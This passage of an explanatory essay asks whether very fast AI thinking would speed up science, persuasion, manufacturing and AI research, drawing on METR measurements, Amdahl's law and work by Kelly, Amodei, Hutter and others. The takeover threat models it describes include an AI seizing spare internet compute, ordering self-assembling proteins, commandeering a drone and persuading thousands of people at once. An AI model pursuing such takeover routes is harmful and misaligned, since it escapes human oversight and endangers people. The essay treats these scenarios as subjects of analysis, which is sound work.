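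METR doesn't publish exact completion times because they vary a lot with the provider and the setup. Suppose an agent at standard speed takes a quarter as long as a person. If Ultrafast made the agent 5.6 times faster, it would work at about 22 times human speed. That multiplier is plausible for software tasks that current models can do, though neither METR nor Cerebras reports having measured it. It also excludes the time people spend dealing with failures. If an agent fails half the time and a person has to check which attempts failed, the checking takes up much of the time saved.

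Speed is harder to estimate for very large jobs. Suppose a company's agents take ten days to translate a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another. A programmer translating 500 lines a day by hand would need 1,000 working days, or about four years.

Four years is about 150 times as long as ten days, but that ratio should not be treated as the model's speed multiplier. Many copies of a model can translate different files at once, and the ratio then measures their combined output. Translation also suits AI unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do, which makes mistakes easier to find.

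Writing the code would be a small part of such a job. At 10 tokens per line, the finished code comes to 5 million tokens. A single copy of a model writing 65 tokens per second could write that in about 21 hours, or in less than two at Ultrafast's peak speed. Most of the ten days would go into understanding the old code, compiling the new code, testing it and fixing what fails.

### Where agents fall behind

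Agents do less well when a job requires a long series of new ideas. In July 2026, METR (2026) compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contributors had set 82 records since May 2024, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR first estimated how much it cost people to make progress, by interviewing two leading contributors and having a model estimate the effort behind each record. Together these suggested that a 1% improvement took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 per hour. METR then gave six agents up to $10,000 each, over five days, to improve on a record from March 2026. This budget covered both the AI itself and the GPUs for its experiments. METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people start to get better results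 for the money than the agent does.

The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be random noise. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. GPT-5.5 tried around 650 variants, most of them small changes to settings. The contest's maintainer liked some of the agents' ideas and would have accepted about 70% of them, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He would have rejected others as too brittle, including one that froze part of the model just before the finish.

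These results also give a rough estimate of speed. Opus 4.8 matched human value for money at $3,300, when it had improved the record by about 1.3%. A person would need about 21 hours to make the same improvement. The agent took about 40 hours, assuming it spent its $10,000 evenly over the five days. It therefore took about twice as long as a person on this task, even though it writes many times faster than a person speaks. The human figure is uncertain, and METR thinks it is probably too low because it leaves out time that contributors spent reading and discussing ideas. The agents also spent much of their time on experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

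METR explains the pattern by comparing the work to picking apples. An agent can quickly collect the fruit within its reach, but the rest is too high, so a second day of picking brings in much less than the first. People pick more slowly but can reach higher. This would explain why running a successful agent for twice as long doesn't double the gain, and why agents also beat people at low budgets but lost to them at high ones in two earlier tests, RE-Bench (2024) and PaperBench (2025). If this is right, a faster agent would run out of ideas sooner. The newer models in the speedrun did keep finding small improvements as they spent more, so their limit was less sharp than the comparison suggests.

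The result depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if people need only $1,000 for each 1% improvement, and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000. The tested models are also out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, all released before the article appeared. METR expects that agents will at some point stop falling behind at high budgets, and that the expenditure horizon will then no longer be a meaningful measure.

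### Time horizons and judgment

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI completes successfully half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human, so the time horizon does not measure the AI's speed, even though its unit is hours. To estimate it, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of its tasks, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that relates the human time for a task to the AI's chance of success, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

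METR's time horizon doesn't depend on how long the AI takes. One model might do an eight-hour task in ten minutes, a speed multiplier of 48, and another might take two weeks, which is slower than a person, yet both could have a time horizon of eight hours. Doing many short tasks doesn't lengthen the horizon either, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

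METR's older tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, states that some abilities are still improving exponentially and puts the doubling time in METR's original plot at four months. That doubling time measures AI progress, which could continue at the same rate without the models thinking any faster.

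Time horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to the project, as a new contractor would be. Someone who already knew the project would need less time. METR also designed its original tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success. Steady gains on these tasks are therefore compatible with the modest NanoGPT results, where agents had to improve on the best ideas of a community that had already found most of the easy gains.

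The models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Newsroom America reports that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised, and said that much more work was needed to understand how models do on open-ended tasks.

A likely reason is how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer immediately. It is much harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to become clear, as in choosing a research direction. A model that produces a poor research plan in four seconds has no speed multiplier for planning research, though this weakness may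 not last.

### How much of the scenario exists

AI systems can now write hundreds of times faster than people speak. They can also do expert-level work on many tasks with checkable answers, especially in software, and typically finish several times faster than a person. On the fastest hardware, they are probably more than ten times faster at some of these tasks.

The risk arguments involve a system that can do everything a person can, much faster. No current system fits that description, because speed relative to a person varies so much between tasks. A system may be 20 times as fast as a person at a routine programming job but slower at searching for new ideas, so an average of the two would be misleading.

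Present systems also fall well short of the highest speeds in those arguments. If a model needed as many words as a person to think something through, it would have to generate about 33,000 tokens per second to think 10,000 times as fast as a person talks. That is 44 times Ultrafast's peak and allows 30 microseconds per token. In a model with 100 layers and two matrix multiplications per layer, each multiplication could take at most 0.15 microseconds, but the smallest one in Erdil's example takes 4.5 microseconds on an A100. Engineers might close that gap with faster hardware or shallower models. They could also raise the speed multiplier on the same chips by training models to reach the same conclusions in fewer tokens.

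## What faster thinking buys when the outside world keeps its pace

A system that thinks thousands of times faster than a person may still think badly, and it may spend most of its time waiting for the outside world. Either problem would limit the benefit of its speed.

### A fast mind of the same quality

More time helps a mind only with problems it could eventually solve. At a million times normal speed, the dog in Vinge's example would live a thousand years in less than nine hours, but it would presumably have the same kinds of thoughts dogs already have.

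Humans can eventually solve a great many problems because they write down their results and build on them. The people who built the first computers had much the same brains as the people who made polished stone axes. A fast human-level mind could use centuries of subjective time in the same way, though Vinge doubted that this could go on indefinitely. He thought that a mind whose capacity never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and that a human-level mind running a million times faster would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At that speed, three weeks contain more than 57,000 years of thinking. An AI may not get bored, but METR's speedrun test suggested that it can run short of ideas.

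The clearest gain from speed is time to prepare and check. At 1,000 times human speed, a two-second pause in a conversation is equivalent to 33 minutes of thought, enough to draft several replies and look for mistakes in the best one. At 100 times human speed, an AI negotiator with eight hours to answer a company's offer can do the equivalent of 33 days of round-the-clock thinking. The extra time removes errors that come from haste or distraction. It helps less with errors that come from a false belief, because an AI that relies on the same belief to check its work won't find them.

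A fast mind can also examine more options, but this advantage shrinks when choices branch. Suppose a planner has ten possible moves at every step and examines every sequence. Looking six steps ahead means examining a million sequences. A planner that is 10,000 times faster can examine 10 billion in the same time, which takes it ten steps ahead, a gain of only four. In general, if there are b options at each step, a speed multiplier of k adds this many steps:

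extra steps = log k ÷ log b

A better planner would recognize that only three of the ten moves at each step deserve attention. It could then look more than 12 steps ahead by examining a million sequences, so knowing which moves to ignore helps more here than thinking 10,000 times faster.

### Amdahl's law

Most jobs mix thinking with other steps, such as waiting for a delivery or a test result. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and thinking makes up a share p of it. If thinking becomes k times faster, that part shrinks to p/k, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The new total is (1 − p) + p/k, so the whole job speeds up by:

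speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k)

However large k becomes, the speedup never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − p).

| Share of the job that is thinking (p) | Speedup if thinking is 100 times faster | Speedup if thinking is 10,000 times faster | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.99 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

If a year-long project is 90% thinking, the other steps take 36.5 days. A mind at 100 times human speed does the thinking in 3.3 days and finishes the project in about 40. Making that mind another 100 times faster would save only about three more days, while halving the time for the other steps would save 18.

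Very high thinking speeds are useful only for jobs that consist almost entirely of thought. A mind that thinks at 10,000 times human speed can finish a job 5,000 times faster only if everything except thinking takes up no more than about 0.01% of the original time, or about 14 seconds of a 40-hour week.

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, though his original paper contains no equations. Amdahl (1967), which discusses machines with many processors, observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, and that this work seemed to be sequential. Amdahl thought designers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it by two thirds. Extra processors could therefore raise a computer's output by a factor of five to seven at most.

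The usual reply is that people take on larger jobs when they get a better machine. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, described three physics simulations on a computer with 1,024 processors. With 0.4% to 0.8% of the work serial, Amdahl's law would allow a speedup of roughly 110 to 200, but Gustafson's team measured 1,016 to 1,021. They had made the simulations larger to suit the machine, which added parallel work but hardly any serial work. They then compared the running time with the time one processor would have needed for the same large job.

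A fast mind could also take on larger jobs. A biologist who has to wait a month for a result might spend a week planning the next experiment. At 100 times human speed, an AI could put more than eight years of thought into the plan during that month, but the result would arrive no sooner. Gustafson's measure is suited to calculating how much work a machine can do in a fixed time, while Amdahl's is suited to calculating how soon it can finish a particular job, such as developing a vaccine. The extra planning would get the vaccine finished sooner only if it made some later experiments unnecessary.

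### Slow machines and slow people

Critch's 2022 comparison of humans with a crowd in slow motion leaves out the time a fast AI would spend waiting for the outside world. He asked listeners to imagine AI systems all over the world deciding and acting ten million times faster than people, so that one calendar year would give them ten million subjective years. Humans would be like plants among them. Critch wanted something more general than a single story of AI disaster because, when he told people one, they thought of a way to prevent it and stopped worrying.

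Critch judged from an informal trial that people who watched the video spent considerably more time coming up with their own ideas about what could go wrong than those who only heard the comparison, but the post reports no measurements. The trial also could not show whether people's views became more accurate, which was one commenter's main concern. Another commenter estimated from the frame rates that the footage was only about 26 times slower than life, which would mean that a multiplier of 26 is enough to make a crowd look almost frozen.

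The commenters' strongest objection was to the word "acting". Motors and limbs have their own time scales, and moving them faster takes energy that rises with the square of the velocity:

kinetic energy = ½ × mass × velocity²

A robot arm that moves a one-kilogram part at 1 metre per second gives it half a joule of energy. At 100 metres per second, the part needs 5,000 joules, and the arm has a hundredth of the time to supply them, so it needs a million times the power. To reach that speed within 10 centimetres, the part would have to accelerate at about 5,000 times the force of gravity. Engineers do not build ordinary machines to survive this. An AI that took over a military drone could choose its targets more cleverly, as one commenter suggested, but the drone would fly no faster.

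Smaller machines can move more quickly. Hanson expects faster brain emulations to use proportionally smaller bodies, so an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would have a body about a millimetre tall. Such a body would suit delicate work on small objects, but moving a shipping container would still need a large machine and take about as long as it does now.

A fast AI also has to wait for people whenever it needs a signature, a password or a pair of hands. The participants in the discussion suggested two ways to reduce this delay. The AI could talk to thousands of people at once, giving each full human-level attention, so it would not depend on any one person answering quickly. It could also replace people with machines where machines can do the work, and one participant argued that AIs able to do this would out-compete those that kept waiting.

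The same participant compared the situation to a war or a commercial rivalry in which one side gets only four days a year. That side has about a hundredth of its rival's time, and meeting in a very secure room would hardly make up for the difference. The comparison is fair for planning and negotiation, but it also gives the faster side a full year to act. A fast AI has that advantage only where it does not depend on slow machines or people.

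### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

In *Thinkism* (2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly attacked a scenario that advocates of rapid AI takeoff had published, and predicted that "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared. In the scenario, the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. In a few more hours it works out how artificial proteins fold, then emails laboratories a rush order for them. Two days later the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

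Kelly thinks the scenario confuses intelligence with work. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that one can solve a problem just by thinking hard enough. Nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the existing papers, because the papers do not contain the necessary data. Getting that data requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles.

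Simulation is the obvious way to avoid waiting for the outside world. Vinge wrote that natural selection tests every variation in the real world, while people can test many ideas in their heads and so solve some problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines to run such simulations at much higher speeds. Kelly agrees that simulations will run faster, but points out that someone has to check them against real cells or atoms, which don't speed up. This is a good reason not to trust a new simulation straight away. The objection has less force once the simulation has passed enough tests, just as engineers can rely on tested models to predict whether a beam will hold before they build the bridge.

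Kelly allows that a super AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly, so his argument rules out instant results but doesn't establish how long they would take. He goes beyond this argument when he tells readers that they can relax. His main example is immortality, which would require a great deal of new biology, but some harmful projects might need much less.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* concludes instead that the limits to prediction are real but put no meaningful ceiling on what AI could do. It also finds no substantial minimum for the time AI would need to reach superhuman ability, and considers it plausible that AI systems could become major or even dominant actors within days or weeks. The paper claims only that such a rapid change hasn't been ruled out, so it could still be unlikely. Kelly's examples do show that some achievements take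 a minimum amount of time, at least until someone finds a different way to reach them.

### Amodei's limits and the ways round them

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He does not expect them to transform the world in seconds or days, but he finds it just as implausible that they would add very little.

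Amodei borrows from economics the idea that extra intelligence adds little when something else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He names five factors that might limit progress in this way. One is the speed of the outside world, including cells, hardware and people. When each experiment depends on the last, a project has a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce. Another is a lack of data. Particle physicists, for example, already have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.

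The third limit is complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so better calculation extends a forecast very little. If the error doubles every day, a starting measurement 1,000 times more precise extends the forecast by only ten days, and thinking faster does not improve the measurement. The fourth limit comes from laws, habits and institutions, such as the rules for clinical trials. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would respect these, so they offer less reassurance about an AI with harmful goals. The last limit is physical law, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

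Amodei expects intelligence to find ways round many of these limits over time, though never round physical law. An AI might develop a laboratory test that replaces experiments on live animals, help to build a larger particle accelerator, or improve the way clinical trials work. In terms of Amdahl's law, this would reduce the share of the job that does not speed up. Amdahl similarly observed that computer engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, but that at any given time it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the next, because they would already have removed any that were easy.

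AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, is a partial example. Amodei notes that it did much better than decades of carefully designed physics models. It can often predict a structure in minutes that might once have taken months of laboratory work to determine. But its developers trained it on structures that other scientists had spent decades measuring, so the experiments had to come first.

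Amodei guesses that powerful AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He believes that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people more than once, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy searching. Some of the discoveries also seem to come later than they could have. He gives the example of CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool about 25 years after they learned of it.

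The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but did not show by experiment that they were part of an immune system until 2007. Cleverer scientists might have guessed sooner, but part of the delay was spent finding out what CRISPR was. The tenfold figure remains an informed guess by someone whose company develops this kind of AI.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress in biology into one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as fast. The difference comes from steps that must happen one after another. If a discovery needs four successive rounds of experiments that each take a year, no AI could complete it in one year, but over four years enough AIs and laboratories could complete a thousand such discoveries in parallel.

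Better ideas can shorten a clinical trial even when faster thinking can't. Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, because researchers need very large trials to detect a small benefit. The number of patients required falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with five times the benefit needs about a twenty-fifth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks they could have done it in about two. His tenfold estimate depends on the AI choosing better drugs and experiments than people would, so it is weak evidence of what speed alone could achieve.

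An AI that needs years to cure cancer could still be dangerous, and Amodei does not draw Kelly's conclusion that people can relax. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on the dangers of AI, he repeats the same definition of powerful AI and writes that this is the level of AI that raises concerns for civilization.

### From mathematics to manufacturing

Faster thinking helps some fields much more than others because thinking makes up a different share of the work in each. The shares in the table below are illustrative assumptions, and real projects within each field would differ widely.

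| Work | Main steps that do not speed up | Assumed share of thinking | Speedup if thinking is 100 times faster | Speedup if thinking is 10,000 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Long computer calculations, checking by other people | 99.9% | 91 | 909 |
| Software | Building and testing programs, learning from users | 95% | 17 | 20 |
| Persuading one person | The conversation, the other person's deliberation | 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
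| Laboratory biology | Growing cells and animals, chemical reactions | 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Manufacturing | Machining, construction, transport | 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Mathematics benefits most from faster thinking, because a proof requires no materials and a computer can check it if it is written in a suitable formal language. The mathematics row is the only one where going from 100 to 10,000 times human speed makes much difference. If human mathematicians have to understand a proof before anyone uses it, waiting for them could soon take longer than finding the proof.

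Faster thinking helps with software almost as much as with mathematics when the goal is clear and the tests are automatic. A mind at 100 times human speed would wait the equivalent of 33 hours for a 20-minute test, but more computers can often shorten the test. They cannot shorten the weeks it takes to learn whether customers use a new feature. AI research also needs long computer experiments, a bottleneck that ordinary programming may not have.

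The figure for persuasion assumes four hours of preparation for each one-hour conversation. Preparation can shrink to seconds, but the conversation still takes an hour because the listener cannot follow faster speech. Speed helps much more when there are many people to reach. A person would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, to prepare for and hold 10,000 such conversations. An AI thinking at 10,000 times human speed, with enough connections, could prepare for them all in four hours and hold them all at once in another hour. The people it contacted might still not agree. They may need days to decide, and they may talk to each other and become suspicious.

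In laboratory biology, choosing experiments well matters much more than thinking quickly. Suppose a project needs 12 rounds, each with two weeks of planning and analysis and six weeks of growing cells. A person would finish in 96 weeks, and an AI that did the thinking instantly but ran the same experiments would need 72. If the AI could learn as much from four well-chosen rounds, it would finish in 24 weeks. Kelly's objection applies to the six weeks of cell growth in each round, and Amodei's reply applies to the number of rounds.

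Manufacturing gains the least from faster thinking, as long as it relies on existing factories. Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run into other bottlenecks, such as hardware production and energy. In a separate essay, Vinding adds that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would drive no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. Most machines that produce or use energy already reach 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so engineers could double their efficiency only once or twice.

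Vinding also observes that computing power has grown exponentially for decades while economic growth has stayed fairly stable or slightly declined. This is evidence that more computing power does not automatically speed up everything else. But for most of that time computers could take over only a small part of the thinking in most jobs, so Amdahl's law predicts a small effect. An AI that could do all of the thinking would raise the limit on the overall speedup. It could also design better factories and robots, though somebody would still have to build the first of them with the machines and energy available at the time.

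## Whether fast AI researchers would speed up AI itself

A fast AI could use its speed to make AI even faster. Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines that design better machines, but a simpler version of the argument only requires them to design faster ones.

### The arithmetic of a speed explosion

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, traces this version to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and quotes a short statement of it that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. For decades, computing speed doubled about every two years. Yudkowsky assumes that each doubling takes two years of research, then imagines that AIs as capable as human researchers take over the job. After two years they have doubled their own speed, so the next two years of research take them one calendar year. The following doublings take six months, three months and so on. The total is finite:

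2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After ten doublings the AIs run 1,024 times faster than at the start, and about 34 hours remain before the formula gives an infinite speed. Hutter expects the laws of physics to keep the speed finite, but today's computers are so far from the physical limits that it could still increase enormously.

The philosopher David Chalmers combined growth in speed with growth in intelligence in a 2010 paper. He also listed obstacles that might stop the process, including diminishing returns, limits on intelligence itself, disasters, and a decision by people not to go ahead. Hutter and Chalmers both consider such a decision the most likely obstacle, though not a very likely one.

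The sum is finite only because all of the work speeds up. If the first two-year round consisted of 18 months of thinking and six months of making and installing new chips, and the chips took six months in every later round too, the total time would grow without limit.

| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Length of round, thinking only | Length of round, with fixed delay | Total time, thinking only | Total time, with fixed delay |
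| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 2 | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2nd | 4 | 12 months | 15 months | 36 months | 39 months |
| 3rd | 8 | 6 months | 10.5 months | 42 months | 49.5 months |
| 5th | 32 | 1.5 months | 7.1 months | 46.5 months | 65 months |
| 10th | 1,024 | 1.4 days | 6 months | 48 months | 96 months |

With the delay, no round can take less than six months, so the total time grows without limit and the speed never becomes infinite. This is Amdahl's law applied to each round. The AIs still reach 1,024 times their original speed in eight years, while human researchers at the old pace would have needed 20.

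The argument also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each takes 1.5 times as much as the last, each round is only a quarter shorter than the one before, and the total time doubles to eight years. If each takes twice as much, every round lasts two years and progress does not accelerate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate. The "two years of research" behind each doubling of computing speed therefore involved more work each time.

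### More speed or more intelligence

Hutter also distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. He imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world. If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their world equally, the only change the inhabitants notice is that the world outside seems to slow down. If the extra power adds more inhabitants instead, the society may invent things sooner, but no individual becomes more intelligent.

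Speeding up only the minds gives them more time to think about each observation. Hutter expects this to improve their decisions, though perhaps only until they have learned all they can from the available information. Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. A program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly will not play better on a faster computer, whereas chess programs are far enough from perfect play that extra speed still helps. Hutter suspects that people are far below any general ceiling on intelligence, but cannot rule out that they are close to it.

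A faster copy of an AI researcher starts a feedback loop only if it can find better designs. Hutter thought an intelligence explosion was implausible without more computing power, even if AIs improved their own algorithms. Today's dispute is largely about this kind of "software-only" intelligence explosion, because developers can adopt a better algorithm without first building a factory.

Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model as good as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between its release in 2019 and 2026. But researchers made that progress while their supply of chips was growing quickly, so it does not show how much they would have made with a fixed supply.

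### Substituting thought for experiments

Researchers improve AI models by thinking of changes and then testing them, which involves training models on large numbers of chips. Faster minds would speed up the thinking but would not add chips. Progress could speed up enormously if careful thought can replace many of the experiments, but access to chips will limit it if every promising idea needs a large test, however clever the researcher is.

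Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula for combining two equally important inputs, thinking (T) and compute for experiments (C), is:

research effort = (½ × Tʳ + ½ × Cʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of T × C. The table shows the effect of increasing thinking while compute stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort with 100 times the thinking | Research effort with 10,000 times the thinking |
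| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

The row for 0.5 matches Amdahl's law for a job that is half thinking. The speedup from more thinking has an upper limit at any value below 1, but no limit at values above 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) conclude in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that a software-only explosion is possible if σ is above 1, provided that new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to become so much easier to find over time that a fixed team of human researchers could set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

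They then estimated σ from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time. If companies responded by increasing compute per employee more than in proportion to the change in relative price, compute and researchers are good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

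But the largest models were growing too, so a test at close to full scale needed more compute each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which research depends on the number of near-full-scale experiments rather than the amount of compute. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

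The two estimates support opposite conclusions, and the data are too limited to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This especially weakens the second estimate, because it implies that the number of near-full-scale experiments never changed.

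### The slow corporation

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and the forecaster Eli Lifland compare three imaginary AI companies in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025). Each company uses the same total compute, equivalent to 10 million H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
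| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Today's median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI staff think 50 times faster than people. They get 50 years of thinking time in a calendar year, but their chips run no faster, so they have a fiftieth as much computing power for each year of thinking.

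SlowCorp's staff have vast computing power but almost no time to decide how to use it. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's results. They reason that if losing that much thinking slows progress tenfold, gaining as much should speed it up by about the same factor. They conclude that AutomatedCorp would make algorithmic progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times faster.

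Anyone who believes that less thinking would cripple AI research but more would hardly help has to explain why today's mix of people and chips happens to be the point where extra thought stops mattering. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several possible explanations. One is that an input may be useful only within a narrow range. A wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the crop, but a hundred times the usual water adds little. They doubt that this applies to AI research, because the field has increased its compute more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without finding such a range for compute.

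However, part of SlowCorp's trouble would come from using methods designed for a company with more time, and AutomatedCorp would get no matching benefit. A commenter raised a more serious objection, that the bottleneck is the number of near-full-scale experiments. The largest models have grown along with the supply of chips, so that number may not have increased since 2012, however much total compute grew.

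One reply in the discussion was that AutomatedCorp could build smaller models. If it used about 1,000 times less training compute, it could run far more tests near the size of its final model, but it would lose the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress. At 20 times the normal rate of progress, it would make up those four years in about ten weeks. The commenter asked in return whether researchers could have developed reasoning models by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2, which may be too weak to reason at all. If some discoveries appear only at large scale, AutomatedCorp would miss them no matter how fast its staff thought.

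### Choosing better experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can get more out of the same compute. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt served as the standard. Models and humans had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

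Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It needed 2.3 times less compute than the experts to reach a given score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and an average run cost about a thirtieth as much. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The result supports the view that better thinking can replace some experiments, at least when feedback comes quickly and somebody else has chosen the problem. It is less clear evidence about speed, because the models could think as long as they liked within a limit of 120 hours per run, and their advantage came from choosing well. The improvement is also narrower than the three-month figure suggests, because the rapid gains are in how soon the models reach an expert's result. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the final scores, they found no acceleration. Scores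 relative to the experts had doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

### From more code to faster research

AI companies have already automated much of their programming. According to an Anthropic securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), the company's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had reported an eightfold increase for the second quarter, but relative to the 2021 to 2024 average. The baselines differ, so dividing 45 by eight does not give the growth between the two quarters. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality.

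Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built a model in 2026 to estimate how much faster research becomes when code output rises eightfold. This research speedup is close to a speed multiplier for the staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains a fourfold gain of this kind as AI help that is as valuable to the company as having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking.

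Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI had not sped up the other half. With an elasticity of 1 between coding and other work, research becomes √8, or about 2.8, times faster. Other elasticities barely change the answer, because researchers adjust how they spend their time:

- At an elasticity of 0.5, they would move most of their time to other work once coding became easy. To produce eight times as much code anyway, they must be coding about 23 times faster per hour, and research speeds up by a factor of 2.7.
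- At an elasticity of 2, they would spend more of their time coding. An eightfold rise then requires coding to be only 4.8 times faster, and research speeds up by a factor of 2.9.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa's central figure is 1.83, which would make the real increase in Anthropic's output about 4.4 times and reduce the research gain to 2.1. Engineers may also write code they would not have bothered with before. Kwa's own estimate is about 2.5, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

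For a 45-fold increase, the same model gives 3.7 to 12, depending on the elasticity, so the newer figure is much less informative. At the low end, coding would have to be about 550 times faster per hour, and it seems more likely that much of the extra code adds little to research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at model progress instead of the amount of code. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple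 were near 1.3 or 3.

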